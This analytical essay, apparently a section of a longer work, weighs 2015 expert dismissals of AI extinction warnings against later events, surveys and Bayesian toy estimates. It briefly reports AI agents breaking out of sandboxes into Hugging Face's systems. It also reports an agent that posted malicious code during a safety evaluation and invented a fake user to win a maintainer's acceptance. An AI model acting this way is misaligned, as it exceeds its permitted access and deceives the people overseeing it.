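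LeCun's best evidence that something is missing comes from driving. At a 2026 summit in India, he asked why systems that win mathematics olympiads cannot learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). When asked there whether superintelligence would come soon, he answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime. Yet he told Manyika that machines would undoubtedly match people in every domain eventually, after "a few conceptual breakthroughs". LeCun was right in 2015 about what the field needed, but it then succeeded in an area he wasn't focused on, so he is a better guide to what is missing than to how long it will take to find.

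He still argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He told TIME that designers could build in objectives that a system cannot violate, and that writing them would be somewhat like writing laws for people. But people find loopholes in laws, and lawmakers can close a loophole only if they are still in charge when somebody finds it. He also compared AI to jet airliners, which engineers made safe over decades, though TIME's editors noted that thousands of passengers died in the process.

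In 2016 LeCun had argued that a takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes. The clearest test of that argument came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents did not worry him and were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes meant to confine them were "leaky and horribly designed". Russell could accept this whole explanation, which implies that a leading laboratory had just made one of the mistakes LeCun described. A break-in is still very far from a takeover, but this one shows that competent companies make such mistakes, which makes a series of them less far-fetched than LeCun suggested.

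His tone has hardened more than his arguments. In January 2015 he asked for precautionary measures and guidelines. In 2026 he called Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, "deluded", and described the warnings by AI executives as the worst marketing campaign imaginable. The complaint about marketing resembles his old fear that hype would cost the field its funding. He also has an interest in the outcome. He once admitted to TIME that working at Meta, Facebook's parent company, coloured his opinion "to some extent". He now chairs AMI Labs, which is developing the alternative to language models that he recommends, though he held that technical view before he had the company.

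### Ng

Ng's conclusion has not changed, though his reasons for it have changed a good deal. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

In 2015 Ng's main argument was that the danger was far off, and he spoke of hundreds or even thousands of years. By March 2026 he was saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was decades away, according to QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, which is roughly what surveys on this subject call high-level machine intelligence. He has cut his estimate by a factor of about ten without presenting it as a change of mind. The comparison with Mars no longer works at that timescale, because people routinely plan decades ahead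 for pensions, power stations and the climate.

Ng has also dropped his argument about jobs. In 2015 he called superintelligence a distraction from the unemployment that AI would cause. In August 2026 he rejected the idea of a "job apocalypse", according to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026), a summary of a long interview. He said AI could do 30–40% of many jobs and that this made the rest of the work more valuable.

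Ng has added an argument about motives. His *Written Statement* for the US Senate, from December 2023, says that large companies exaggerate the danger to obtain regulation that shuts out competitors, non-profits to raise money, and individuals to gain fame. Some of them may, but Bengio, Hinton and the researchers who answered anonymous surveys had no competitors to shut out, and Ng himself grants that some people's fears are sincere.

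The statement also contains an estimate of the risk, which Ng had not offered in 2015. He multiplies three probabilities for the next hundred years. An AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 1 in 1,000), the other leading systems fail to notice or stop it (less than 1 in 100), and it acquires the means to do so (less than 1 in 100):

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

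Ng calls this an illustration with debatable assumptions. It is more useful than the comparison with Mars because a critic can dispute each number. The second number is doubtful if all the leading systems come from similar training and share the same faults. Ng based the first number partly on the observation that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law, but a system can know what people want and do something else. According to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who spoke after Hinton in Toronto, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code during a safety evaluation in 2026 and then invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer to accept it.

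A tiny result like Ng's is also very sensitive to the chance that the whole calculation is wrong. If there is one chance in a hundred that he has misjudged the problem and the true risk is 1%, the total is at least

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

which is a thousand times his figure.

### Hassabis and Suleyman

In February 2015 Hassabis said that AI was "many, many decades" from anything that should worry people. Eight years later he signed the statement on extinction risk from AI. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), he said that AGI was only a few years away, that the public was right to be concerned, and that society did not have long to prepare. He still describes himself as a "cautious optimist".

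Hassabis also said that the only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years was how well transformers, the network design behind language models, worked for language. He stressed the commercial effect, saying that chatbots turned AGI into something that money and engineering could scale up. This produced the race between companies that he says he had feared since DeepMind's early years. The ethics board he negotiated in 2013 supports that recollection. He would have preferred a single international laboratory like CERN, even if that delayed AGI by ten years.

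Suleyman's position is the hardest to classify. In September 2023, four months after signing the statement on extinction, he called existential risk "a completely bonkers distraction" from practical problems such as privacy and bias (Confino, 2023, *AI’s existential threat is a ‘completely bonkers distraction’*). He had called it "a real distraction" in 2015. Yet in the same interview he wanted governments to restrict AI that improves itself, perhaps by licensing it like anthrax, which suggests he did see loss of control as a practical problem. By November 2025 he was running Microsoft's AI division. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) he asked how anyone would contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and wrote that nobody had given him a reassuring answer. He has not attributed the shift to any particular capability result.

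### Surveys after 2016

Six famous people are a small sample, and the surveys show a different pattern. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by AI Impacts, asked a new group of machine-learning researchers many of the same questions as the 2016 survey. The share who wanted society to prioritize safety research more had risen from 48% to 69%, but the median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was still 5%. The survey took place in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't explain the rise.

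*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was again 5%, and about 70% of researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Their timelines changed much more. The year by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance fell from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. For the automation of all occupations, it fell from 2164 to 2116, so the strange gap between answers to these two similar questions, which had appeared in 2016, remained.

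Respondents also took Russell's problem more seriously, with 13% placing it among the most important problems in the field, compared with 5% in 2016. But they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems. So the typical researcher came to expect earlier dates but not a higher risk, whereas Bengio came to expect both.

These surveys can't show how many individuals changed their minds. The field had grown greatly, and the 2023 survey drew respondents from six publication venues instead of two, so many of them had probably not been researchers in 2015. Researchers who think the danger is high also don't always support safety work. Grace (2017) pointed out in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, discussing the first survey, that a person may expect catastrophe and think nothing can prevent it.

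### How the 2015 forecasts have held up

Whether human-level AI existed in December 2026 depended on the standard. LeCun granted that AI systems could win mathematics olympiads, but Ng still listed gaps such as writing a doctoral thesis or learning to drive somewhere unfamiliar after a few minutes' practice, according to The AI Wire. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, said he would probably have called the current systems AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, 2026).

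| Forecast | How it stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Musk, 2014: something seriously dangerous within five years, ten at most | The deadline passed in November 2024 without a catastrophe |
| Ng, 2015: dangerous AI in hundreds or thousands of years | Not yet decided, but Ng now says decades for AGI |
| Hassabis, 2015: many, many decades from anything worrying | Wrong, judging by what he signed in 2023 |
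| Hinton, 2015: something like common sense within a decade | Roughly right for language, disputed for the physical world |
| Hinton, 2015: full AI no sooner than 2070 | Not yet decided, but he had abandoned it by 2023 |
| Legg, 2011: even odds of human-level AI by 2028 | Not yet decided |

Legg's forecast looks best, though the date itself has not proved him right. He gave a 10% chance by 2018 and 50% by 2028. With a straight line between those points, he expected human-level AI by the end of 2026 with a probability of

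$$10\% + 8 \times 4\% = 42\%$$

If it has not arrived, Legg had given that outcome a 58% chance. Someone certain of a much later date would have given it 100%, which is less than twice as much, so its absence is weak evidence of which of them was right. The speed of progress is stronger evidence, and it favours Legg.

Other researchers' forecasts have since moved towards Legg's. Bengio shortened his from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years. Hassabis, who sounded far more cautious than Legg in 2015, now expects AGI within a few years.

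The most distant dates come from the question about all occupations, for which the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance by 2116. That date depends on the slowest occupation, and a system can master a mathematics test long before it can do every office job. Those researchers had not seen the systems of 2026. If their date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence is about right, Ng's "decades" will be accurate and "hundreds of years" will still be wrong.

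### Were the forecasts unreasonable at the time?

Researchers who saw AI programs fail every day had good grounds in 2015 for thinking that human-level AI was far off, even if their forecasts proved wrong. Half the field would have agreed with a date in the 2060s. Nobody had invented the transformer yet, and even Hassabis, who had spent his career aiming at AGI, did not foresee how far it would go with language. He recalled at Stanford that DeepMind's first program spent months failing to win a single point at Pong, and that he had wondered whether the company was ten or twenty years too early.

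They had much weaker grounds for being sure. The date by which the surveyed researchers gave even odds of arrival moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, and a forecast that can shift that much in a year cannot rule out an early arrival. Ng's doubts about looking more than five years ahead applied to "hundreds of years" as much as to any early date.

Researchers who expected superhuman AI to be far off made a separate judgement when they gave its risks low priority. Bengio now says that he paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. He illustrates the error with an example from 1939. Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi's estimate may have been good, but he was wrong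 to treat a 10% chance of something so dangerous as a reason to relax. LeCun avoided that mistake in January 2015, when he called the danger remote but still asked for precautions.

### What a change of mind in 2023 says about 2014

Bengio and Hinton show that a capability result can alarm an expert who had stayed fairly calm through years of argument. But the results of 2012–2015 alarmed neither of them, and they knew those results better than Musk, Hawking or Gates did. If those results frightened the people who gave the warnings, the reason was something other than expert judgement.

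Unlike DeepMind's Atari system, ChatGPT was also something the public could use. LeCun told TIME that the main novelty of the 2023 wave was that people had "something to play with". In 2014 the public could read about the Atari system playing Breakout, but only a few people, such as DeepMind's investors, could see how fast the work was going. So the reaction to ChatGPT is a poor guide to how outsiders reacted to the Atari system.

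Asking the people who gave the warnings what moved them wouldn't settle the matter either. Eleven years later, Hinton recalled being an optimist about machines smarter than people, but he hadn't sounded like one to Bostrom in 2015.

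## Do the dismissals show that AI progress did not trigger the warnings?

There is a short argument that they do. Deep-learning researchers understood the results of 2012–2015 better than Hawking, Musk or Gates did, and the results did not alarm them, so something else must have alarmed the others. Popular Science used half of this argument when it introduced LeCun, Bengio and the founders of Vicarious in January 2015: "If anyone knows whether it's time to panic, it's these researchers." Sofge was asking whether the fear was justified. Getting from the researchers' calm to the cause of other people's fear takes more steps:

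1. If capability results triggered the warnings, those results contained something alarming.
2. The people who produced the results, or worked with the same methods, were best placed to notice it.
3. Having noticed it, they would have said so in public.
4. They dismissed the warnings instead.
5. So capability results did not trigger the warnings.

The dismissals don't rule out AI progress as the trigger, because a result can frighten people even if every expert is calm about it. Someone who reads that a program taught itself to play video games, for example, may imagine that the program has abilities it doesn't have.

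The later steps of the argument have smaller faults. Alarmed researchers might have kept quiet. Also, Ng dismissed the warnings, but LeCun dismissed them only in part and asked for precautions, and Legg did not dismiss them. At most, the dismissals are evidence that expert judgement of the results did not start the alarm.

### Three explanations of the wave

- A: The results alarmed people who were able to judge them, and those people alarmed everyone else.
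- B: News of the results, and of the sums companies paid for AI start-ups, alarmed outsiders, whatever the insiders thought.
- C: Arguments, chiefly Bostrom's book, persuaded people, and the results were only background.

AI progress is a trigger under both A and B, so anyone who wants to show that it did not trigger the warnings has to rule out both. The insiders' calm does not count against B, because under B their opinions made no difference.

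Most of the people who gave the warnings were outsiders, but that doesn't settle the matter either. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, followed their statements through the press and into European, British and American policy documents between 2014 and 2018. He calls them "expanding experts", people with authority in one field who comment on another, and notes an "overall absence of experts" in the debates. That overstates the absence, because Russell helped write the first warning on the timeline. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos singled out Hawking and Musk for popularising doomsday scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI programming. People without that knowledge can still react to news, be persuaded by a book, or repeat what a worried expert has told them in private, so the public record alone can't exclude A.

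### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much the dismissals should count as evidence. Let $D$ be the fact that prominent practitioners publicly dismissed the warnings, and give each explanation a starting probability of one in three. Suppose the probability of $D$ is 0.1 under A, 0.6 under B and 0.7 under C. These figures are invented. The figure for A is low because alarmed researchers would not normally call the alarm silly. The figures for B and C are higher because insiders would have no special reason for alarm, and the coverage would irritate some of them enough to object.

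Equal starting chances cancel out, which leaves

$$P(A \mid D) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.6 + 0.7} \approx 7\%$$

The same calculation gives B about 43% and C 50%. The dismissals count heavily against A but barely favor C over B. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another, is 6 for B over A and about 1.2 for C over B.

A does poorly only because of the 0.1 figure. Practitioners had other reasons to sound calm, such as their employers' interests and fear of another funding collapse, so a defender of A could raise the figure to 0.5.

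| Explanation | Chance of dismissals | Result | Chance of dismissals, revised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: alarmed insiders | 0.1 | 7% | 0.5 | 28% |
| B: news reaching outsiders | 0.6 | 43% | 0.6 | 33% |
| C: arguments | 0.7 | 50% | 0.7 | 39% |

With the revised figure, A loses less than six percentage points from its starting chance of 33%, and the dismissals hardly matter.

The original figure is also too low because A doesn't require most practitioners to have been alarmed. One worried insider with a famous friend might have been enough. But 0.5 is probably too high. Most researchers who answered the 2016 survey gave the problem a low priority even though they weren't trying to reassure a reporter, which means much of the calm was real. With a figure of 0.3, the probability of A would be about 19%.

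### The dismissals were replies

The researchers dismissed the warnings after others had raised the subject of killer robots, so their dismissals are not independent readings of the results. Sofge had contacted his interviewees for a print story and published their answers early because Gates had just joined what Sofge called "the A.I. panic of 2015". Several of his questions were about Musk's remarks, and none of the questions he reported were about ImageNet or Atari.

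A researcher could have found the Atari program unsettling and still thought "summoning the demon" was an absurd description of it. The more extreme a warning is, the more likely experts are to reject it whichever of the three explanations is right, and the less their rejection helps us choose between them.

Many of the researchers who dismissed the warnings may also have been giving a first reaction. GiveWell had tried early in its investigation to find out why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with the arguments. In August 2015 it wrote that they had paid limited attention to the risks before the open letter. It had looked hard for sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risks, and had approached senior computer scientists, but found the objections largely unconvincing. It agreed with Russell that many critics were responding to a story about conscious machines with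 negative emotions. If so, their responses show much more about what they thought of that story than about how they interpreted AI results.

Two earlier pieces of evidence avoid the problem. Müller and Bostrom surveyed the most-cited AI authors in 2012 and 2013, and LeCun gave his interview about the singularity ten weeks before the article in The Independent. Neither suggests that the new results had caused alarm, and both are better evidence against A than anything Ng or LeCun said in 2015. But the survey closed months before DeepMind posted the Atari preprint, so only LeCun's interview dates from between the preprint and the warnings, and it gives one man's view of the field.

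### Seven people

It is tempting to count each of the seven people who made most of the well-known dismissals as a separate piece of evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 6 for each person, the combined ratio would be

$$6^7 = 279{,}936$$

which would make A practically impossible. That calculation requires the seven opinions to be independent. But reporters put similar questions to these people within a few weeks, often about the same remarks by Musk, and two of the seven ran the same company. Together they count for little more than one or two independent opinions.

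The way reporters find people to quote weakens the evidence further. Imagine twenty prominent practitioners, each with a 60% chance of being alarmed by the results. The chance that at least seven of them stay calm is

$$\sum_{k=7}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.4^k\, 0.6^{20-k} \approx 75\%$$

So reporters could probably have found seven calm researchers even if the results had alarmed most of the field. Strong evidence against the claim that AI progress triggered the warnings would have to show what proportion of researchers were calm. The 2016 survey comes closest, but it did not include a question about whether the ImageNet or Atari results had changed anyone's mind.

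### Neil Lawrence's account

An event can alarm the public without alarming experts. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at the University of Sheffield, described such a case in a short history of the debate he wrote in January 2016. He thought the debate began when Google bought DeepMind. The purchase "set off" a chain of events, and the media began asking how far away superintelligence was. Musk, an investor in DeepMind who had read Bostrom's book, became convinced that AI was a threat, and other people who knew little about the technology joined in. Lawrence wrote that to the researchers behind the recent advances, the idea that their "faltering steps towards artificial perceptual systems" were anywhere close to a demon "seemed ridiculous".

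Explanation B is mostly right, though Bostrom's book also influenced Musk. Lawrence also called his colleagues "the progenitors of the approaches which instigated these fears". He thought the fears were ridiculous and that his own field's methods had set them off, and these views are consistent. Bengio took a similar view when he said that demonstrations anyone could understand had reminded the public of science fiction. Both researchers thought their work had caused the alarm, so the short argument is wrong to treat the researchers' calm as proof that it had not.

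Lawrence is a good witness to his colleagues' mood, though "the researchers" leaves out Legg, who shared the fears. He also partly explains the timing of the dismissals. At the banquet after the NIPS conference in December 2014, he and several others discussed how the public debate might affect their research. They disagreed about priorities, but all thought they should join the debate because otherwise someone else would speak for them. The best-known dismissals appeared over the next three months. Lawrence doesn't say the banquet led to any of them, and his own contribution was a series of articles on data and privacy. But at least some researchers had decided to speak up because of the warnings, which is another reason not to treat what they said as an independent assessment of the results.

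He is a weaker witness on Musk, whose worries began earlier than his account implies.

### Musk's investments as a channel

Musk named no AI result that had worried him when he told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind and Vicarious to keep an eye on AI. He said there was "potentially a dangerous outcome". *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, a discussion on LessWrong, reproduces part of the exchange. He mentioned *The Terminator* when asked what the danger was, and said "I don't know" when asked what anyone could do about it. When an interviewer suggested escaping to Mars, he answered that the AI would "chase us there pretty quickly".

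Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, traces Musk's worry about AI to 2012, when he met Demis Hassabis at a conference. Musk told him that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told Musk to add AI to his list of threats, because machines could become superintelligent and perhaps decide to get rid of people. Musk decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor it.

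None of the three explanations fits this conversation well. Hassabis, a practitioner, alarmed Musk, which fits A, but he did it with an argument, which fits C. He made the argument about two years before Bostrom's book and more than a year before DeepMind published anything about Atari. In Isaacson's account, Hassabis did not show Musk a program or mention one. Ng's and LeCun's opinions are irrelevant here because Musk got his opinion from another expert.

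Capability results may have mattered more to Musk once he had his stake. According to Inverse, he told Vanity Fair in 2017 that the investment gave him "more visibility into the rate at which things were improving". This fits his November 2014 Edge comment about "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind". His spokespeople confirmed to International Business Times that he had written the comment, which some readers had doubted.

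In *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, the LessWrong thread about Musk's comment, one participant wondered whether Musk had seen something at DeepMind that the public had not. Another pointed to the company's continuing work on reinforcement learning and to its Neural Turing Machines, networks that learn to write to and read from a separate memory. DeepMind had published both lines of work. A third, who had a technical background in AI, replied that sitting in on "cutting edge tech demos" did not make anyone an expert. Even if that is right, a demonstration can alarm a non-expert. Musk may have been responding to real results that he wasn't qualified to judge, which would fit B better than A.

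Dataconomy's *Tesla Motors and SpaceX CEO Elon Musk Expresses Concern* quotes a longer version of the comment, in which Musk also says he had "never raised this issue until recent months". He must have meant in public, because according to Isaacson he had raised it almost obsessively with Google's co-founder Larry Page since 2012. Something then led him to go public in 2014, two years after he began to worry. It was probably not Bostrom's book, which came out shortly after the CNBC interview.

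Google's purchase of DeepMind is a better candidate for the trigger. Isaacson reports that Musk and Page argued heatedly at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Page thought that machines more intelligent than people would simply be the next stage of evolution, and accused Musk of favouring his own species. When Musk heard at the end of the year that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise enough money to stop the deal. They spent an hour on a video call with Hassabis, and Musk told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." Musk was objecting to the buyer, unlike a newspaper reader who was struck by the price. He was also reacting to a purchase rather than a new capability, although he would hardly have cared who owned DeepMind if he had expected its research to fail.

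All this depends on what people remembered a decade later, and Musk's memory of the dates is not reliable. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026, in Fortune) reports that he testified in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that his concerns had crystallised at a meeting with Page in 2015. But by 2015 he had been warning the public for months, and Isaacson places the same insult about species at the party in 2013. The trial was about why Musk had helped to found OpenAI in 2015, which may have influenced how he told the story. Both versions make the quarrel with Page central, and neither mentions a capability result.

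Hassabis's behavior is also evidence against A. By 2016 he was telling Technology Review with satisfaction that Hawking had stopped warning about AI since they met. He had also given Musk what the magazine calls an "anti-pep talk". If the results had alarmed insiders, who then alarmed outsiders, Hassabis should have become more worried as the Atari program improved, and passed that worry on. Instead he alarmed Musk before the program was published and tried to calm him afterward.

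### Other speakers, other triggers

Hawking's route was different from Musk's. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, notes that the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about AI, inspired Hawking and Russell's article in The Independent. The article's content, however, came from people who had studied the question for years. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Daniel Dewey interviewed on existential risk* points out that the article cited the institute's work. Bostrom directed the institute, so his arguments reached Hawking's readers before his book did.

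The warnings therefore had no single trigger. An insider's argument alarmed Musk, a film prompted Hawking's article, and Gates was answering a stranger's question after Musk and Hawking had made the subject famous. A claim about "the" trigger has to be about why the warnings reached so much of the public when they did.

### What the purchase added

Some of the public coverage began with Google's purchase of DeepMind. On 28 January 2014, the day after Google confirmed the deal, a Harvard blog post, *Google DeepMind society too must ask more ethical questions* (2014), argued that the acquisition and Google's planned ethics board were a hint that society too should think harder about AI. In an article the following week, Lin and Selinger connected the deal with seven robotics companies that Google had bought in December alone. They asked whether Google wanted to create something like Skynet,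 the murderous network in the *Terminator* films, but acknowledged that this might be gossip that arose because facts were missing.

*Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*, the Center for Journalism Ethics' round-up of the coverage, describes a Huffington Post article that suggested the views of Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, as a possible reason for the ethics board. The article quoted what he told LessWrong's interviewer in 2011: "Eventually, I think human extinction will probably occur." It also listed rules for the board that James Barrat had drawn up with help from AI researchers. Barrat had published *Our Final Invention*, a popular book on the danger, in 2013.

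Newspapers were discussing AI and human extinction about six months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, so the book cannot have triggered that discussion. But the discussion would have had little content without earlier arguments. Reporters wrote about AI that week because of Google's money, and they got their frightening material from Legg and Barrat. Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute also commented on the ethics board. Explanations B and C overlap so much here that the question of which one was responsible may have no answer.

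The purchase did not prompt every expert to raise an alarm. In a news report that the Oxford Martin School reproduced, Murray Shanahan welcomed the ethics board and talked about short-term issues and jobs. Alexander later listed him among the researchers who took superintelligence seriously.

DeepMind's Atari results may also have helped cause Google's purchase of the company. If Google paid several hundred million dollars because of what the program could do, then without those results there would have been no deal and no stories about it. AI progress would then be an indirect trigger of the warnings, even if no reader in January 2014 had heard of the Atari program. Hassabis negotiated the terms during much of 2013, and Google could have seen the program in private before the December preprint. In Isaacson's account, Musk also contributed to the purchase by describing DeepMind to Page a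 few weeks after talking with Hassabis.

By December 2014 people were reacting mainly to one another. 9to5Google quoted Hassabis as saying that his company was on the first rungs of the ladder and "still playing Atari games currently," but the reporter still found it "chilling" that so many smart people were afraid.

### What the book added

The best evidence for C comes from the second half of 2014. In December, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) said the media were "buzzing" about the subject because of Bostrom's book and comments by Musk and Hawking. It did not mention a capability result or a purchase. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) later described the book's effect on the discussion as "outsized".

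*Superintelligence* also sold far better than its style would suggest. The New Yorker called it "a dense meditation" and noted with some surprise that it had become a best-seller. A best-seller can create public interest or benefit from existing interest, and Musk had recommended the book to his followers about a month before the American edition. He recommended Barrat's too, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*. Barrat had made a similar case a year earlier, in an easier style, but no comparable wave of interest followed. Google's purchase and the first warnings by Hawking and Musk came between the two books, which suggests that news had created an audience for Bostrom. This evidence is only suggestive, because Bostrom's book was also more rigorous, and an Oxford philosopher may impress reviewers more than a documentary maker does.

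The arguments had also reached some people without the book or the news. By 2015, GiveWell's staff had discussed AI risk informally for several years, and thought it worth investigating because the stakes were high and few philanthropists were paying attention. Musk had joined the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk several months before he spoke at MIT, according to the centre's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*. So he had contact with the people making these arguments as well as with the laboratories.

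### What would separate news from arguments

The dismissals can't distinguish B from C, so the most useful evidence would be a weekly count of articles about losing control of AI from 2012 to 2015. If news of results and money triggered the warnings, the count should jump after Google confirmed the purchase in January 2014 and again after the *Nature* paper of February 2015. If Bostrom's book triggered them, the main rise should follow its publication, and the articles should use its examples and reasoning. Articles that only report what Musk said would need to be counted separately, because they would appear under either explanation.

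Even one clear jump would be worth more than all the dismissals. In the invented example, the odds of B against C ended at 6 to 7. Suppose that the coverage doubled in the month after the purchase, and that such a rise has a probability of 0.6 under B and 0.2 under C. The new odds are

$$\frac{6}{7} \times \frac{0.6}{0.2} = \frac{18}{7}$$

which, if these are the only two explanations left, gives B a chance of 72%.

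The existing counts are too coarse to distinguish January 2014 from September 2014. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) examined three decades of articles in The New York Times and found that the share of AI articles expressing a fear of losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s. Some of that rise came before 2014. The paper quotes a 2009 Times article about Horvitz's Asilomar meeting that opens by describing computer scientists as "impressed and alarmed by advances in artificial intelligence".

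Nerlich searched a news database for articles that mentioned AI and "existential risk" and found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a marked rise only from about 2017. Her count makes the 2014–2015 wave of coverage look small, but her search would have missed many of its articles, because Musk said "existential threat" and Hawking spoke of "the end of the human race".

Her British articles contain a useful comparison. In 2012 Martin Rees, Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn founded Cambridge's centre for existential risk, with AI among its main concerns. The press covered it widely, and some tabloids named it the centre for "Terminator studies". Prominent people were making the argument to newspapers in the same year as the ImageNet win, yet the famous warnings did not begin until 2014. Arguments alone were not enough in 2012, so something that changed in the next two years made the difference.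 DeepMind's results and its sale to Google both fall in that period.

Weekly sales of *Superintelligence* would help show whether Musk's recommendation made the book popular or it was already selling. Letters and emails from 2012 to 2014 would be better evidence than interviews, because they would record what Musk, Hawking and Gates had read or seen before each of them spoke.
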